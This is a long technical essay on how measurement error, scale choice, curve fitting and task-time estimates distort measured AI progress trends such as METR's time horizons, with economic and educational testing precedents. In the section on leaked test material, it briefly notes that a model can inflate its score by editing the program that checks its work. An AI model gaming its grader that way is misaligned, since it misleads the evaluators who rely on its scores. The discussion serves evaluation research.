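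The ability scores have equal intervals in the sense that one more unit of α adds the same number of logits on every task, because β is the same for every model and task. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the unit real. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that some regard odds and log-odds as meaningful quantities, while others reply that any increasing transformation of the scores would fit the data equally well. Lewis accepts that a model of this type can give equal intervals, but only in the log-odds of passing test items.

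### Rate claims that survive a change of scale

How much of this matters depends on the claim. The table lists common claims about progress and the conversions that leave them true.

| Claim | Conversions it survives |
|---|---|
| One model is more capable than another | Any increasing function |
| Models reached a given level in a given month | Any increasing function |
| One developer reached a given level six months after another | Any increasing function |
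| The rate of progress doubled abruptly at a given date | Any smooth increasing function with no flat spot at that level |
| The rate of progress doubled gradually over several years | Only ax + b |
| A test's bias is the same for every model | Only ax + b |
| The measured quantity doubles every four months | Only a change of units, such as hours to minutes |

Abrupt changes in growth depend less on the choice of scale than gradual ones, because the conversion between scales has the same slope just before the change as just after it. Suppose the best horizon is 10 hours when the doubling time falls suddenly from six months to three. Growth in hours also doubles, from about 1.2 hours a month to 2.3. Gradual changes depend more on the scale because the models being compared are far apart on it, and the conversion's slope can differ between them. In the 24-month example, growth is steady in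 doublings but speeds up 16-fold in hours.

An abrupt change can still be false if the scale bends at the level that models have just reached, as the spline does at around 30 minutes. Lewis suspects that such a bend caused the 2024 speed-ups in both the Epoch index and METR's horizons.

Similarly, only some of the more extreme claims about growth depend on the scale. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential on one scale but not on the logarithm of that scale, so "super-exponential" is only clear if the scale is specified. But growth that reaches infinity by a finite date also does so on the logarithmic scale. Even growth to infinity need not mean unlimited capability. In Ord's example, an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model completed the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability, however long the tasks were.

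Some proposed safety rules depend on the measured rate of AI progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold for automated AI research based on this rate. An auditor would choose a measure of progress, establish its past trend and check whether a new model breaks that trend. A sudden break should show up on any reasonable scale. But if progress sped up slowly over several years, two auditors with the same test results could disagree about whether a developer had crossed the threshold, because one had plotted percentages and the other logits.

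## How economists and testing agencies handled changing measurement error

Economists and testing agencies have long relied on statistics they knew were biased. In disputes over US productivity, unemployment and children's reading, they had to work out whether the bias had changed.

### The US productivity slowdown after 2004

Labor productivity is the amount an economy produces per hour of work, after allowing for inflation. In the United States it grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but only 1.3% from 2005 to 2015. Smartphones, online video and social networks spread during the slow years, and several economists suspected that the statistics were missing the benefits. National accounts value output at market prices, so they largely leave out what people gain from free services. Statisticians can also overlook improvements in quality. If they treat this year's better computer as the same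 product as last year's, they overstate inflation and understate growth.

Everyone in the dispute agreed that some growth goes uncounted. But Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, pointed out that this was just as true before 2004. For example, video recorders and cell phones entered the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by around 80%. An undercount can explain the slowdown only if it grew. Missing half a percentage point of growth every year would put measured output steadily further below actual output, but it would not create a slowdown.

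Byrne and colleagues estimated the undercount in both periods with consistent methods. The table shows their corrections in percentage points of annual growth. "Intangibles" here means business spending on things like training, branding and reorganization, which the official accounts don't treat as investment.

| | 1995–2004 | 2004–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Published growth in business labor productivity | 3.26 | 1.44 |
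| Computers and communications equipment | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Software and specialized equipment | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| Intangibles | +0.11 | −0.01 |
| Internet access, e-commerce, globalization and fracking | about −0.10 | about +0.10 |
| Corrected growth | about 3.65 | about 1.72 |

Correcting for measurement error makes the slowdown in growth slightly larger, raising it from the published 1.82 points to about 1.93. Before 2004, the statistics understated growth by about 0.4 points a year. To explain the whole slowdown, that understatement would have had to rise to about 2.2 points a year afterwards, but Byrne and colleagues found only about 0.3.

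The correction for computers and communications equipment halved even though the errors in computer prices had grown. Official figures understated the annual fall in computer prices by 8 percentage points in the first period and 12 in the second. But production moved abroad, and the share of these products in US business output dropped from 2.9% in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014, so the larger price errors had much less effect on measured US output.

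Byrne and colleagues also tried assuming that true software prices had fallen 5% a year faster than the official ones, but only after 2004. This assumption favored the mismeasurement explanation, yet it added just 0.1 points to growth. Counting free digital services would add about 0.3 points, according to estimates that value the time people spend online. Byrne and colleagues argue that most of this benefit doesn't belong in a measure of market output, since watching videos at home is a use of leisure, like playing soccer with one's children. Even if all of it counted, and nothing comparable had gone uncounted before 2004, it would explain only about a sixth of the slowdown.

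Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing for mismeasurement to explain the slowdown. Productivity growth for the whole economy fell by about 0.324 percentage points a quarter, which compounds over 43 quarters to 15% of GDP. That is $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 per American. In slides from August 2016, Syverson raised the estimate to about $3 trillion, or $9,200 a person. By the original estimate, the uncounted benefit had to be $8,400 a person larger in 2015 than in 2004. Showing that people in 2015 valued their phones at thousands of dollars more than they had paid isn't enough, because people in 2004 also valued many things above their price.

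Syverson checked this figure against four kinds of evidence, an approach that Syverson kept in the version published in 2017:

- Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and it slowed no more in those that produced or used more digital technology.
- Most estimates of the benefits of the internet were at least ten times too small to fill the gap. The largest, which put a generous value on people's time online, reached about a third of the missing output.
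- If the digital industries had really produced the missing output, their labor productivity would have risen by 363% in 11 years, or about 15% a year.
- Measured national income had exceeded measured output, as it might if companies were paying workers to make things they then gave away. But this gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and the extra income went to profits, not wages.

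Syverson doesn't regard any one of these as decisive. They also focus on digital technology, so most of them could miss a growing undercount in a field like health care. Byrne and colleagues partly address this possibility, since they found that productivity also slowed in industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, such as retail and most manufacturing. They were less sure about software and specialized equipment, whose prices are especially hard to track. These grew from 57% to 68% of investment in information technology, so the estimates for the later period are less certain. Still, the undercount they found is so far below the 2.2 points needed to explain the slowdown that moderate errors in their corrections would not make up the difference.

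### Rotation group bias in the unemployment rate

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which interviews each household for four consecutive months, pauses for eight, and then interviews it for four more. Every month's sample therefore contains eight groups, one for each interview from first to eighth. Each group should represent the whole country, so apart from noise they should all give the same unemployment rate. In practice, the rate depends on how many times people have already answered, which statisticians call rotation group bias. If the bias were stable, it would distort the trend little, because every month's figure averages over the same mixture of first, second and later interviews.

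Krueger, Mas and Niu (2017), in *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias*, found that the discrepancy had changed over time. Unemployment in the groups at earlier interviews had risen sharply relative to the groups at later ones. The gap jumped after the survey was redesigned in 1994, and they think the growing share of people who don't respond probably contributed as well. In the terms used for AI trends, the redesign caused a step, while rising nonresponse would cause a drift.

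Comparing the groups shows that the bias has changed, but not which groups are wrong. Suppose true unemployment stays at 6% while the rate reported by the four groups at later interviews drifts down to 5.5%. The official average then falls to 5.75%. If instead the rate reported by the four groups at earlier interviews drifts up to 6.5%, the average rises to 6.25%. The gap is half a point in both cases, but the false trends run in opposite directions. Correcting the official rate therefore requires further evidence about which answers are accurate.

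### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students to track what they know. Its 1986 reading results showed large declines since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that these were apparently the first such abnormal results in the program's 18 years, and that officials withheld them while they investigated.

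In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected changes in how NAEP ran the assessment, but could not estimate the effects of those changes from their data.

A panel of 15 experts appointed by the Education Department reached a similar view. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* that students in 1986 had taken the test 22 days earlier than in 1984 and had answered more background questions. The gap between strong and weak students had also widened, and the panel thought the changes might have hurt the weaker students most. It added that the 1984 scores might have been unusually high, because tougher graduation requirements could have pushed more students to drop out, which would have raised the average among the 17-year-olds who stayed.

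One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed, arguing that the declines were real and that the move away from phonics might have hurt the weaker 9-year-olds. The panel's chair, Edward Haertel, accepted that there might be reasons to expect some decline, but replied that curricula don't change that fast. Haertel thought a gradual change in teaching could lower scores a little in two years, but was a poor explanation for so steep a drop.

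In 1988, NAEP gave students both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test. If comparable students do worse on one version in the same year, the difference must come from the test. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analyzed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had recovered by 1988. The large declines probably arose because NAEP had reused the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick and colleagues advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They still did not fully understand the 1986 results, and officials again left those results out of the published trend.

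*Context Effects*, part of NAEP's technical documentation, concludes that changes in context and time pressure can cause unacceptably large errors in measurements of small changes over time. An effect too small to matter when comparing 9-year-olds with 17-year-olds can obscure two years of progress among 9-year-olds.

NAEP then split the assessment in two, as Kolen recounts in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*. The main assessment could change as teaching changed, while a separate one kept the same booklets and procedures to measure the long-term trend. But an unchanged question can still change in difficulty. NAEP asked the same science question about acid rain in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988, and it became easier, presumably because students had heard about acid rain in the news. Keeping a test fixed removes the errors that testers introduce by changing it, but the people or systems taking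 it can still change in ways unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure.

Mazzeo and von Davier's *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design* draws on NAEP's experience to advise PISA, an international school assessment, on keeping its trends stable when the test has to change. It recommends assuming that every change could matter unless there is evidence that it doesn't. When a change might affect results, NAEP runs a bridge study to estimate the effect so that analysts can adjust the trend. NAEP did something similar when it updated the long-term assessment in 2003–04, running the old and new procedures side by side. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, notes that the results differed by just a few points.

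### Differencing removes constant bias but not noise

In all three disputes, the quantity of interest was a difference between measurements. Suppose that two measurements of the same thing have true values c₁ and c₂, a shared bias b, and noise e₁ and e₂. Subtracting the first from the second gives

y₂ − y₁ = (c₂ − c₁) + (e₂ − e₁).

Subtracting one measurement of a subject from a later one removes any bias the two share, but not the noise. If the two random errors are independent and each has variance σ², their difference has variance 2σ². The true change is often much smaller than the differences between subjects, so noise makes up a larger share of the variation in the differenced data.

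Zvi Griliches and Jerry Hausman analyzed this problem in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* (1986). Panel data follow the same people or companies over time. Economists often difference such data to remove whatever is constant about each company, such as good management, before estimating how one variable depends on another. But random error in the explanatory variable makes the estimated slope too flat, and differencing can make this much worse.

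Let V be the variance of the true values of the explanatory variable across companies, and let ρ be the correlation between a company's true values at two dates. Without differencing, and leaving aside the constant company effects, the estimated slope is on average the true slope times

V/(V + σ²).

After differencing, it is the true slope times

(1 − ρ)V/((1 − ρ)V + σ²).

Suppose the noise variance is a tenth of V and ρ is 0.9 from one year to the next. The estimated slope is then 91% of its true value without differencing, but 50% with one-year differences. Longer differences help because companies have more time to change while the noise is no larger. If ρ falls to 0.5 over five years, five-year differences recover 83% of the true slope. Griliches and Hausman showed that researchers can use the gap between the short- and long-difference estimates to estimate the noise and correct for it,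 given some assumptions about how the errors behave over time.

The same trade-off affects AI trends. Measuring the gap between two models' time horizons in doublings removes any error that the shared task suite causes in both. But if each model's estimate also has independent noise with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the gap has noise of 0.7 doublings. At a true doubling time of six months, two models released three months apart differ by half a doubling, so the noise is larger than the real change. Models released two years apart differ by four doublings, and the noise is still 0.7 doublings.

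Acceleration is harder still to measure, because it is a difference between differences. With three models, an analyst has to compare the second gain with the first:

(y₃ − y₂) − (y₂ − y₁) = y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁.

The middle model's error counts twice, so the variance of the noise is 6σ². Suppose the models come out six months apart and the doubling time falls from six months to three after the middle model. The second gain is then two doublings, one more than the first. With the same noise as before, the standard deviation of that difference is 1.2 doublings. Detecting the speed-up reliably takes many more models or a longer period on each side of the change.

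### Noise in scores does not flatten the capability trend

Griliches and Hausman's flattening effect might seem to imply that noisy AI tests understate the rate of progress. They don't, because the effect comes from noise in the variable on the horizontal axis. If x is the true explanatory variable and u is random error in it, unrelated to everything else, the fitted slope is on average close to

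Cov(x, y)/(Var(x) + Var(u)).

Random error in x flattens the fitted line because it spreads the points out sideways without changing y, whereas random error in y only makes the slope less certain.

In a capability trend, the horizontal axis is the release date, which researchers know almost exactly. Errors in the dates would usually have little effect on the trend anyway. For models released evenly over 24 months, the variance of the dates is 48 months squared. Random errors with a standard deviation of one month would add 1 to this, so the fitted slope would be 48/49 of the true one, and a true doubling time of six months would appear as about 6.1 months.

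The flattening does matter when the explanatory variable is measured with random error. For instance, an economist might plot the time that models save programmers against the models' benchmark scores. Random errors in the scores would make time saved seem to depend less on capability than it does.

### How much would the error have to change?

The productivity debate suggests a rule for judging any claim that a trend comes from measurement. The first step is to calculate how much the error would have to change:

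required change in bias = measured change − supposed true change.

Suppose measured horizons double every four months for two years, but a critic believes the true doubling time was seven months. Measured horizons double 6 times in that period, while the critic's rate gives only 3.4 doublings. If the critic is right, the other 2.6 come from the test, so the factor by which it exaggerates horizons must have grown about sixfold over the two years. A constant exaggeration, however large, would not change the doubling time.

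The next step is to find out whether the error changed by that much. Byrne and colleagues applied consistent corrections to both periods, which can reveal drift only in the errors that researchers think to correct. Krueger and colleagues compared groups that should have agreed, which can reveal drift even when its cause is unknown but may leave its direction unclear. NAEP gave both versions of a test to comparable students, which measures the effect of a change in the test most directly but does not detect changes in the students themselves, such as their growing familiarity with acid rain.

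Knowing how much measurement error would have to change to explain a trend is sometimes useful even when nobody can measure how much it did change. Syverson didn't know the true productivity of the digital industries, but the increase required was hard to believe. Often the error explains only part of a trend. In the reading scores, for example, a slight decline remained after the correction. An analyst can then subtract the estimated change in bias and report the remaining trend, with a wider range of uncertainty because the correction is itself an estimate.

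## Errors in human task times and in the curves fitted to them

METR expresses time horizons in human time, so any error in the human times carries over to the horizons. Suppose the recorded time t′ for a task is related to the true time t by

t′ = k × tˢ,

where k and s are constants. Putting this into METR's success curve turns a true horizon h into a measured one of

h′ = k × hˢ, or log h′ = log k + s log h.

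The factor k raises or lowers the whole trend without changing the doubling time. The exponent s is 1 when the recorded times are wrong by the same factor at every task length. If s is above 1, the recorded times exaggerate the difference between short and long tasks, and the measured doubling time is the true one divided by s. Errors in the human times therefore distort the rate of progress only if the factor by which they are wrong depends on task length.

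### Skill, averaging and failed attempts

METR timed skilled professionals, but the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster. If they were faster by the same factor on every task, only the level of the trend would change. The gap can be much larger when some people already know the code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* suggests that people have an advantage over AI in complex environments, probably because they use context. If context helps more on longer tasks, the gap between contractors and maintainers grows with task length. If maintainers were five times faster than contractors on short tasks and 18 times faster on long ones, horizons based on maintainers' times would have risen by 1.8 fewer doublings than horizons based on contractors' times. METR compared the two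 groups on only a handful of issues, too few to show whether the gap depends on task length.

The averaging rule matters less. According to METR's January note, switching from geometric to arithmetic means would make average times about 25% longer. The increase would vary between tasks, because the two means are equal when a task has only one recorded time. But even if the switch lengthened the shortest tasks by 25% and left the longest unchanged, it would remove only 0.3 of the 13 doublings the suite covers.

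Failed attempts are harder to handle. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after five. METR records two hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, would count the second attempt as evidence that the task can take more than five hours, and would give a longer average. METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

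*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares each AI model's success rate with the human success rate at the same task length to find the longest tasks on which the model is still more reliable than people. That task length doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Most of that difference could come from the geometry of two crossing curves. If the human curve has slope β_H and every model's curve has slope β, each doubling of the 50% horizon moves the crossing point by

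β/(β − β_H)

doublings. When the human slope is 72% of the models' slope, this comes to about 3.6, which is the ratio between the two trends. The faster trend is therefore compatible with METR's slope being correct. It is also fragile, since with a human slope of 60% the crossing point would double every 2.7 months. METR gives its human success rates little weight because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The post replies that imperfect human data still reflect progress better than a fixed success rate does. But if people abandoned long tasks out of boredom, the human curve falls too steeply, and the crossing point moves too fast.

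### The November 2026 reanalysis

ErnestScribbler tested several of these choices together by recalculating METR's trend. METR treats each human time as exact. The recalculation allowed for failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks that nobody completed, whose times METR had to estimate roughly. It carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
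|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Shift human times by the typical spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Any of the variations | Doubling times move by less than 10% |

The 2.3-fold shift would occur if, for example, everyone METR recruited were slower than average by the typical amount. METR's estimate of the variation between attempts implies a similar factor of 2.2. A shift like this is close to a pure change in k, which is why the doubling time hardly moves.

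People fail long tasks more often, so counting their failed attempts could have raised later models' horizons more than earlier ones' and changed the growth rate. If it raised the earliest models' horizons by 28% and the latest models' by 47%, the difference would be 0.2 doublings. This is negligible compared with the growth since 2019, and about 7% of a year's progress at three doublings a year.

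### Kwa's case for trusting the slope

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's 2025 study, wrote the January note partly because readers were taking individual horizons too literally. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He thought the important results were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the date when the trend would reach one month of work.

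Kwa's main reason is that horizons in the series range from seconds to hours, so an error of a factor of two is small beside that range, though large for one model. Kwa also argues that using a convention consistently matters more than which one is chosen, and that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than single horizons because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. When METR added independent random errors to the human times, the results barely changed.

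Kwa thinks even the weakest models' horizons don't have to be accurate, and that the slope would be similar whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. This depends on the other models in the fit. A line through only GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give a doubling time of 5.6 months with the lower figure and 7.0 months with the higher one, because the sixfold difference is 2.6 doublings. A separate check by Kwa and colleagues provided better evidence. It found that the 2023–2025 trend without the very short SWAA tasks agreed with the trend since 2019.

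These arguments are convincing for the six-year trend but much less so for the past year or two, because the newest models' horizons depend on METR's longest tasks, whose human times are the least certain.

### Errors that depend on task length

METR may have given harder tasks to better people. Suppose the people timed on 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as the people timed on one-minute tasks would have been on the same work. The recorded times would then cover 8.9 doublings instead of 9.9, giving an s of 0.9, and a true doubling time of 4.0 months would appear as 4.4. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this. With records of who attempted which task, an analyst could compare each person with others who did the same tasks and see whether the fastest people were given the long ones more often.

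Estimated times are a bigger concern. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its enlarged suite that take eight hours or more. The other 84% are estimates, compared with about 20% for shorter tasks. Replacing these estimates with measurements would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

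Tom Cunningham's warning about the acceleration in 2025 concerns these estimates. Overestimates would exaggerate the acceleration, and underestimates would hide part of it. METR can check the estimates against measured times only for tasks that someone has finished, and few of those are long.

In March 2026, METR tested the effect of treating every task estimated at more than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and older models' fell by less. If those tasks really take at least eight hours, overestimates of their length account for at most about a quarter of a doubling. The test leaves out errors below the cap, such as a two-hour task estimated at six hours, and it can't detect underestimates.

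The SWE-bench Verified comparison shows how much length-dependent errors can distort a trend over a short period. The doubling time is about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 104 days on METR's tasks, and faulty time estimates would explain the whole gap if s were about 1.5. Annotators would produce roughly that distortion if they judged two-hour problems correctly but estimated two minutes for eight-minute ones, which fits the explanation Kwa and colleagues gave. Kwa and colleagues didn't re-time every problem, however, so other differences between the two sets of tasks may have contributed.

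### Curve fitting near the end of the task range

Even with perfect human times, fitting a curve to each model's results would still be a problem. For a mid-range model, METR has plenty of easier and harder tasks to locate the point where the curve crosses 50%. For the strongest models, it has few tasks beyond that point and none longer than 30 hours, so the estimate depends heavily on how steeply the curve falls across the tasks it does have.

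Suppose the data establish that a model succeeds on a share p₀ of tasks with length t₀. METR's formula then gives

h = t₀ × (p₀/(1 − p₀))^(1/β).

The table shows what happens if the true slope β is 1 but the fitted curve is too shallow, with a β of 0.8.

| Success rate on two-hour tasks | True horizon | Measured horizon | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 minutes | 21 minutes | −29% |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours | None |
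| 80% | 8 hours | 11.3 hours | +41% |

The weak model appears weaker than it is and the strong one stronger. If developers released these models in order, four doublings of real progress would appear as five, and the measured rate would be 25% too high.

METR made a milder error of this kind until 3 March 2026. Its software did not simply choose the curve that best fitted the results. It maximized

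C × (log-likelihood) − β²,

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well a curve accounts for the observed passes and failures. Subtracting β² is a form of regularization, a standard way to stop a statistical model from chasing noise, but in this case it pulled every curve towards a flat line for no good reason. As the table would predict, METR found that the penalty had tended to reduce weak models' 50% horizons and increase those of strong ones. METR fixed the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. This was the correction that reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

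#### How failures on easy tasks raise the horizon

The logistic curve itself can cause a similar problem. With a β of 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon should fail a one-minute task about once in 720 attempts. Real models fail easy tasks more often than that. Each such failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.6, compared with 0.7 for a failure on a 12-hour task. The fitted curve is therefore shallower, which gives failures on easy tasks a higher probability, and for a strong model the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

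METR demonstrated this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The same change had no substantial effect on other models' 50% horizons, probably because they were further from the end of the task range.

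METR then tried alternatives to the standard method. Some gave all the models the same slope, capped success at 99.5%, or used curves that allow more failures on easy tasks. Others dropped the formula and, for instance, averaged the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two in length. Estimates of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and estimates for earlier models generally differed less. Most of the methods gave recent models shorter 50% horizons than the standard method did, by up to 35%.

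METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time, refitting the curve, and predicting the missing results. A single slope for all the models gave the best predictions. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison and found that the shared slope beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of just over eight hours instead of 12. A shared slope could introduce its own drift if newer models really do lose reliability more gradually as tasks get longer, but the predictions suggest that separate slopes mostly add noise.

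Theory doesn't settle the choice of curve either. Ord proposed in 2025 that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Later curve fits seemed to show that this chance declines as the task goes on. But Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that time-horizon curves can't establish such a decline. If each task has a constant chance of failure per minute, but some tasks are riskier than others, the average success rate across tasks can follow METR's logistic curve exactly whenever β is 1 or less.

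Zhao also found that a step can become harder when it belongs to a longer task. The model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple calculations. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. A researcher therefore can't use a model's failure rate on short tasks alone to work out where its curve should cross 50% on long ones.

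Adding longer tasks is the most direct way to narrow the confidence interval. When METR enlarged its suite, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The improvement didn't last long. Cotra reported that METR had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

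### Classical and Berkson error in task lengths

Random errors in models' scores don't bias the trend, because the trend's horizontal axis is release date. But METR first fits each model's success curve, with human time on the horizontal axis. Random errors in human time can bias the horizons, and their effect depends on which of two kinds they are.

Let x be the logarithm of a task's true length, w the logarithm of its recorded length, and u a random error that averages to zero. Classical error means that

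w = x + u, with u independent of x.

The recorded length scatters around the true one, as when METR times whoever happens to be available. Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, is the reverse:

x = w + u, with u independent of w.

Here the true task length varies around the recorded one. This happens when the recorded length is a well-calibrated guess, or when someone assigns every task in a group the group's average length.

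The two equations look alike, but they differ about the longest tasks. Under classical error, tasks with very long recorded times are disproportionately those whose times came out too long by chance. If the true values have mean μ and variance V, both x and u follow normal distributions, and u has variance σ², the average true value for a given record is

μ + λ(w − μ), where λ = V/(V + σ²).

Classical error multiplies the slope in an ordinary regression by this same fraction, λ. For example, suppose typical tasks take 30 minutes, true lengths have a standard deviation of three doublings, and errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. Then λ is 0.8. Tasks recorded at 16 hours are five doublings above the typical task, but their true lengths average only four doublings above it, or eight hours. Under Berkson error, the true lengths of tasks recorded at 16 hours do average 16 hours (as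 a geometric mean).

A model with a true horizon of eight hours would therefore have a measured horizon of 16 hours under classical error and eight hours under Berkson error. Classical error also makes models with horizons below 30 minutes look too weak, so it steepens the trend by a factor of 1/λ. In this example, a true doubling time of six months would appear as 4.8 months. Berkson error makes the success curve shallower, which shortens the 80% horizon but doesn't change the 50% horizon. In METR's suite, the distortion is less uniform than in this example because most of the uncertainty is in the long tasks.

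#### The SIMEX correction

METR used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", to estimate how much this noise had affected its results. Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, but an analyst can add more, see how the horizons change, and project backwards. METR went through five steps:

1. It estimated the existing noise from tasks that several people had completed, and from tasks with both an estimate and a measured time. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. In natural logarithms, the standard deviations were 0.78 for one attempt, 0.78/√n for the average of n attempts, and 1.05 for an estimate. METR treated the short SWAA tasks as free of noise.
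2. It made 200 copies of the data with extra random errors in the task lengths. The variance of the extra errors was m times that of the existing ones, and METR repeated this for several values of m.
3. It refitted the success curves and horizons for every copy.
4. It fitted the relationship (horizon with extra noise)/(observed horizon) = exp(cm), where c shows how strongly noise inflates the horizon.
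5. It set m to −1. The total noise variance is 1 + m times the original, so this value corresponds to no noise, and the corrected horizon is the observed one times exp(−c).

For Opus 4.6, the correction reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes (or 5 hours 20 minutes with only METR's private tasks). With the shared slope, it fell by 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The two methods' estimates differed by more than three and a half hours before the correction and by 13 minutes after it, so noise may explain much of the original difference.

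The correction did not substantially change the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. This agrees with Kwa's finding that random errors hardly affected the original trend, and means the error was drifting by early 2026. Opus 4.6's measured horizon is 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5's. If only Opus 4.6 needed the correction, the gain would shrink by half, to about 0.64 doublings. Opus 4.5 probably needs some correction too, which would restore part of the gain. The effect on a trend fitted to many models would also be smaller. For example, if the doubling time measured over 12 months was 4.0 months and only the models from the last tenth of that period needed a 36% reduction, the true doubling time would be about 4.5 months.

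The size of the correction is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thought the data already contained, the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from no change in the horizon to a 150% increase. METR couldn't rule out a true reduction of anywhere between 0% and 60%.

METR's use of SIMEX also assumes that all the errors are classical. That is reasonable for measured times, but the times for most of the longest tasks are estimates. If the experts' guesses were well calibrated, their errors would be closer to the Berkson kind, and the correction would reduce the strongest models' horizons too much. METR could investigate this with the tasks that have both a measured and an estimated time. Under pure Berkson error, a doubling of the estimate should go with a doubling of the true length on average, while under classical error it should go with less than a doubling. But few of those tasks are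 long, so the result might not hold for the longest tasks, which matter most.

Nguyen and Fithian avoid part of the problem by letting a task's difficulty for AI vary around the value predicted from its recorded time, which is a Berkson error. Their model suits predictions about tasks whose times were recorded in the same way. But they assume the recorded times are sound, so if long tasks have inflated times, the horizons they calculate will be inflated too.

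## Leaked test material and training aimed at the test

A model can score too high in three ways. It can recall the answers because the test was in its training data. Its developers can train it on the same kind of task, which may raise its score more than its ability elsewhere. Or it can exploit the grader, for example by editing the program that checks its work. All three inflate the measured level of ability, but they distort the measured rate of progress only if the amount of inflation changes from older models to newer ones.

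### How leaked answers change a trend

Let p be the share of tasks a model could solve without having seen them, and q the share whose answers it has memorized. If leaked tasks are of typical difficulty and the model always gets them right, its measured accuracy is

p + q(1 − p).

The error, q(1 − p), comes from leaked tasks that the model would otherwise have failed, so it shrinks as models improve. The table shows the effect on a true rise from 20% to 80%.

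| Leaked share of tasks | Measured accuracy | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% to 80% | 60 | 2.77 |
| 20% throughout | 36% to 84% | 48 | 2.23 |
| Rising from 0 to 20% | 20% to 84% | 64 | 3.04 |
| Falling from 20% to 0 | 36% to 80% | 44 | 1.96 |

If the leaked share q stays constant, the test therefore understates progress in accuracy. The test overstates progress only if q grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. In this example the failure rate falls to a quarter of its starting value, so if 5% of the tasks had leaked at the start, more than 20% would need to have leaked by the end.

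Time horizons behave differently. With METR's formula and a β of 1, the measured success rate crosses 50% at a task length of

h′ = h/(1 − 2q), for q below one half.

If 20% of tasks at every length have leaked throughout the period, every measured horizon is 1.67 times too long, but the doubling time is still correct. If the leaked share instead rises from 0 to 20% over the 24-month example, the leak adds 0.74 doublings to the true four, and the measured doubling time is 5.1 months instead of six.

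We should expect q to rise because later models have more and more chances to see the test. A model trained before the test existed can't have memorized it, unless the questions came from older public material. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions leak more, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and circulate them less. Strong models would solve most of the easy questions anyway, so these leaks inflate their scores less than the formula implies.

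### Evidence that leakage has grown

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models, which are trained only to continue text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some of the models then recited other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced the full question and its reference answer.

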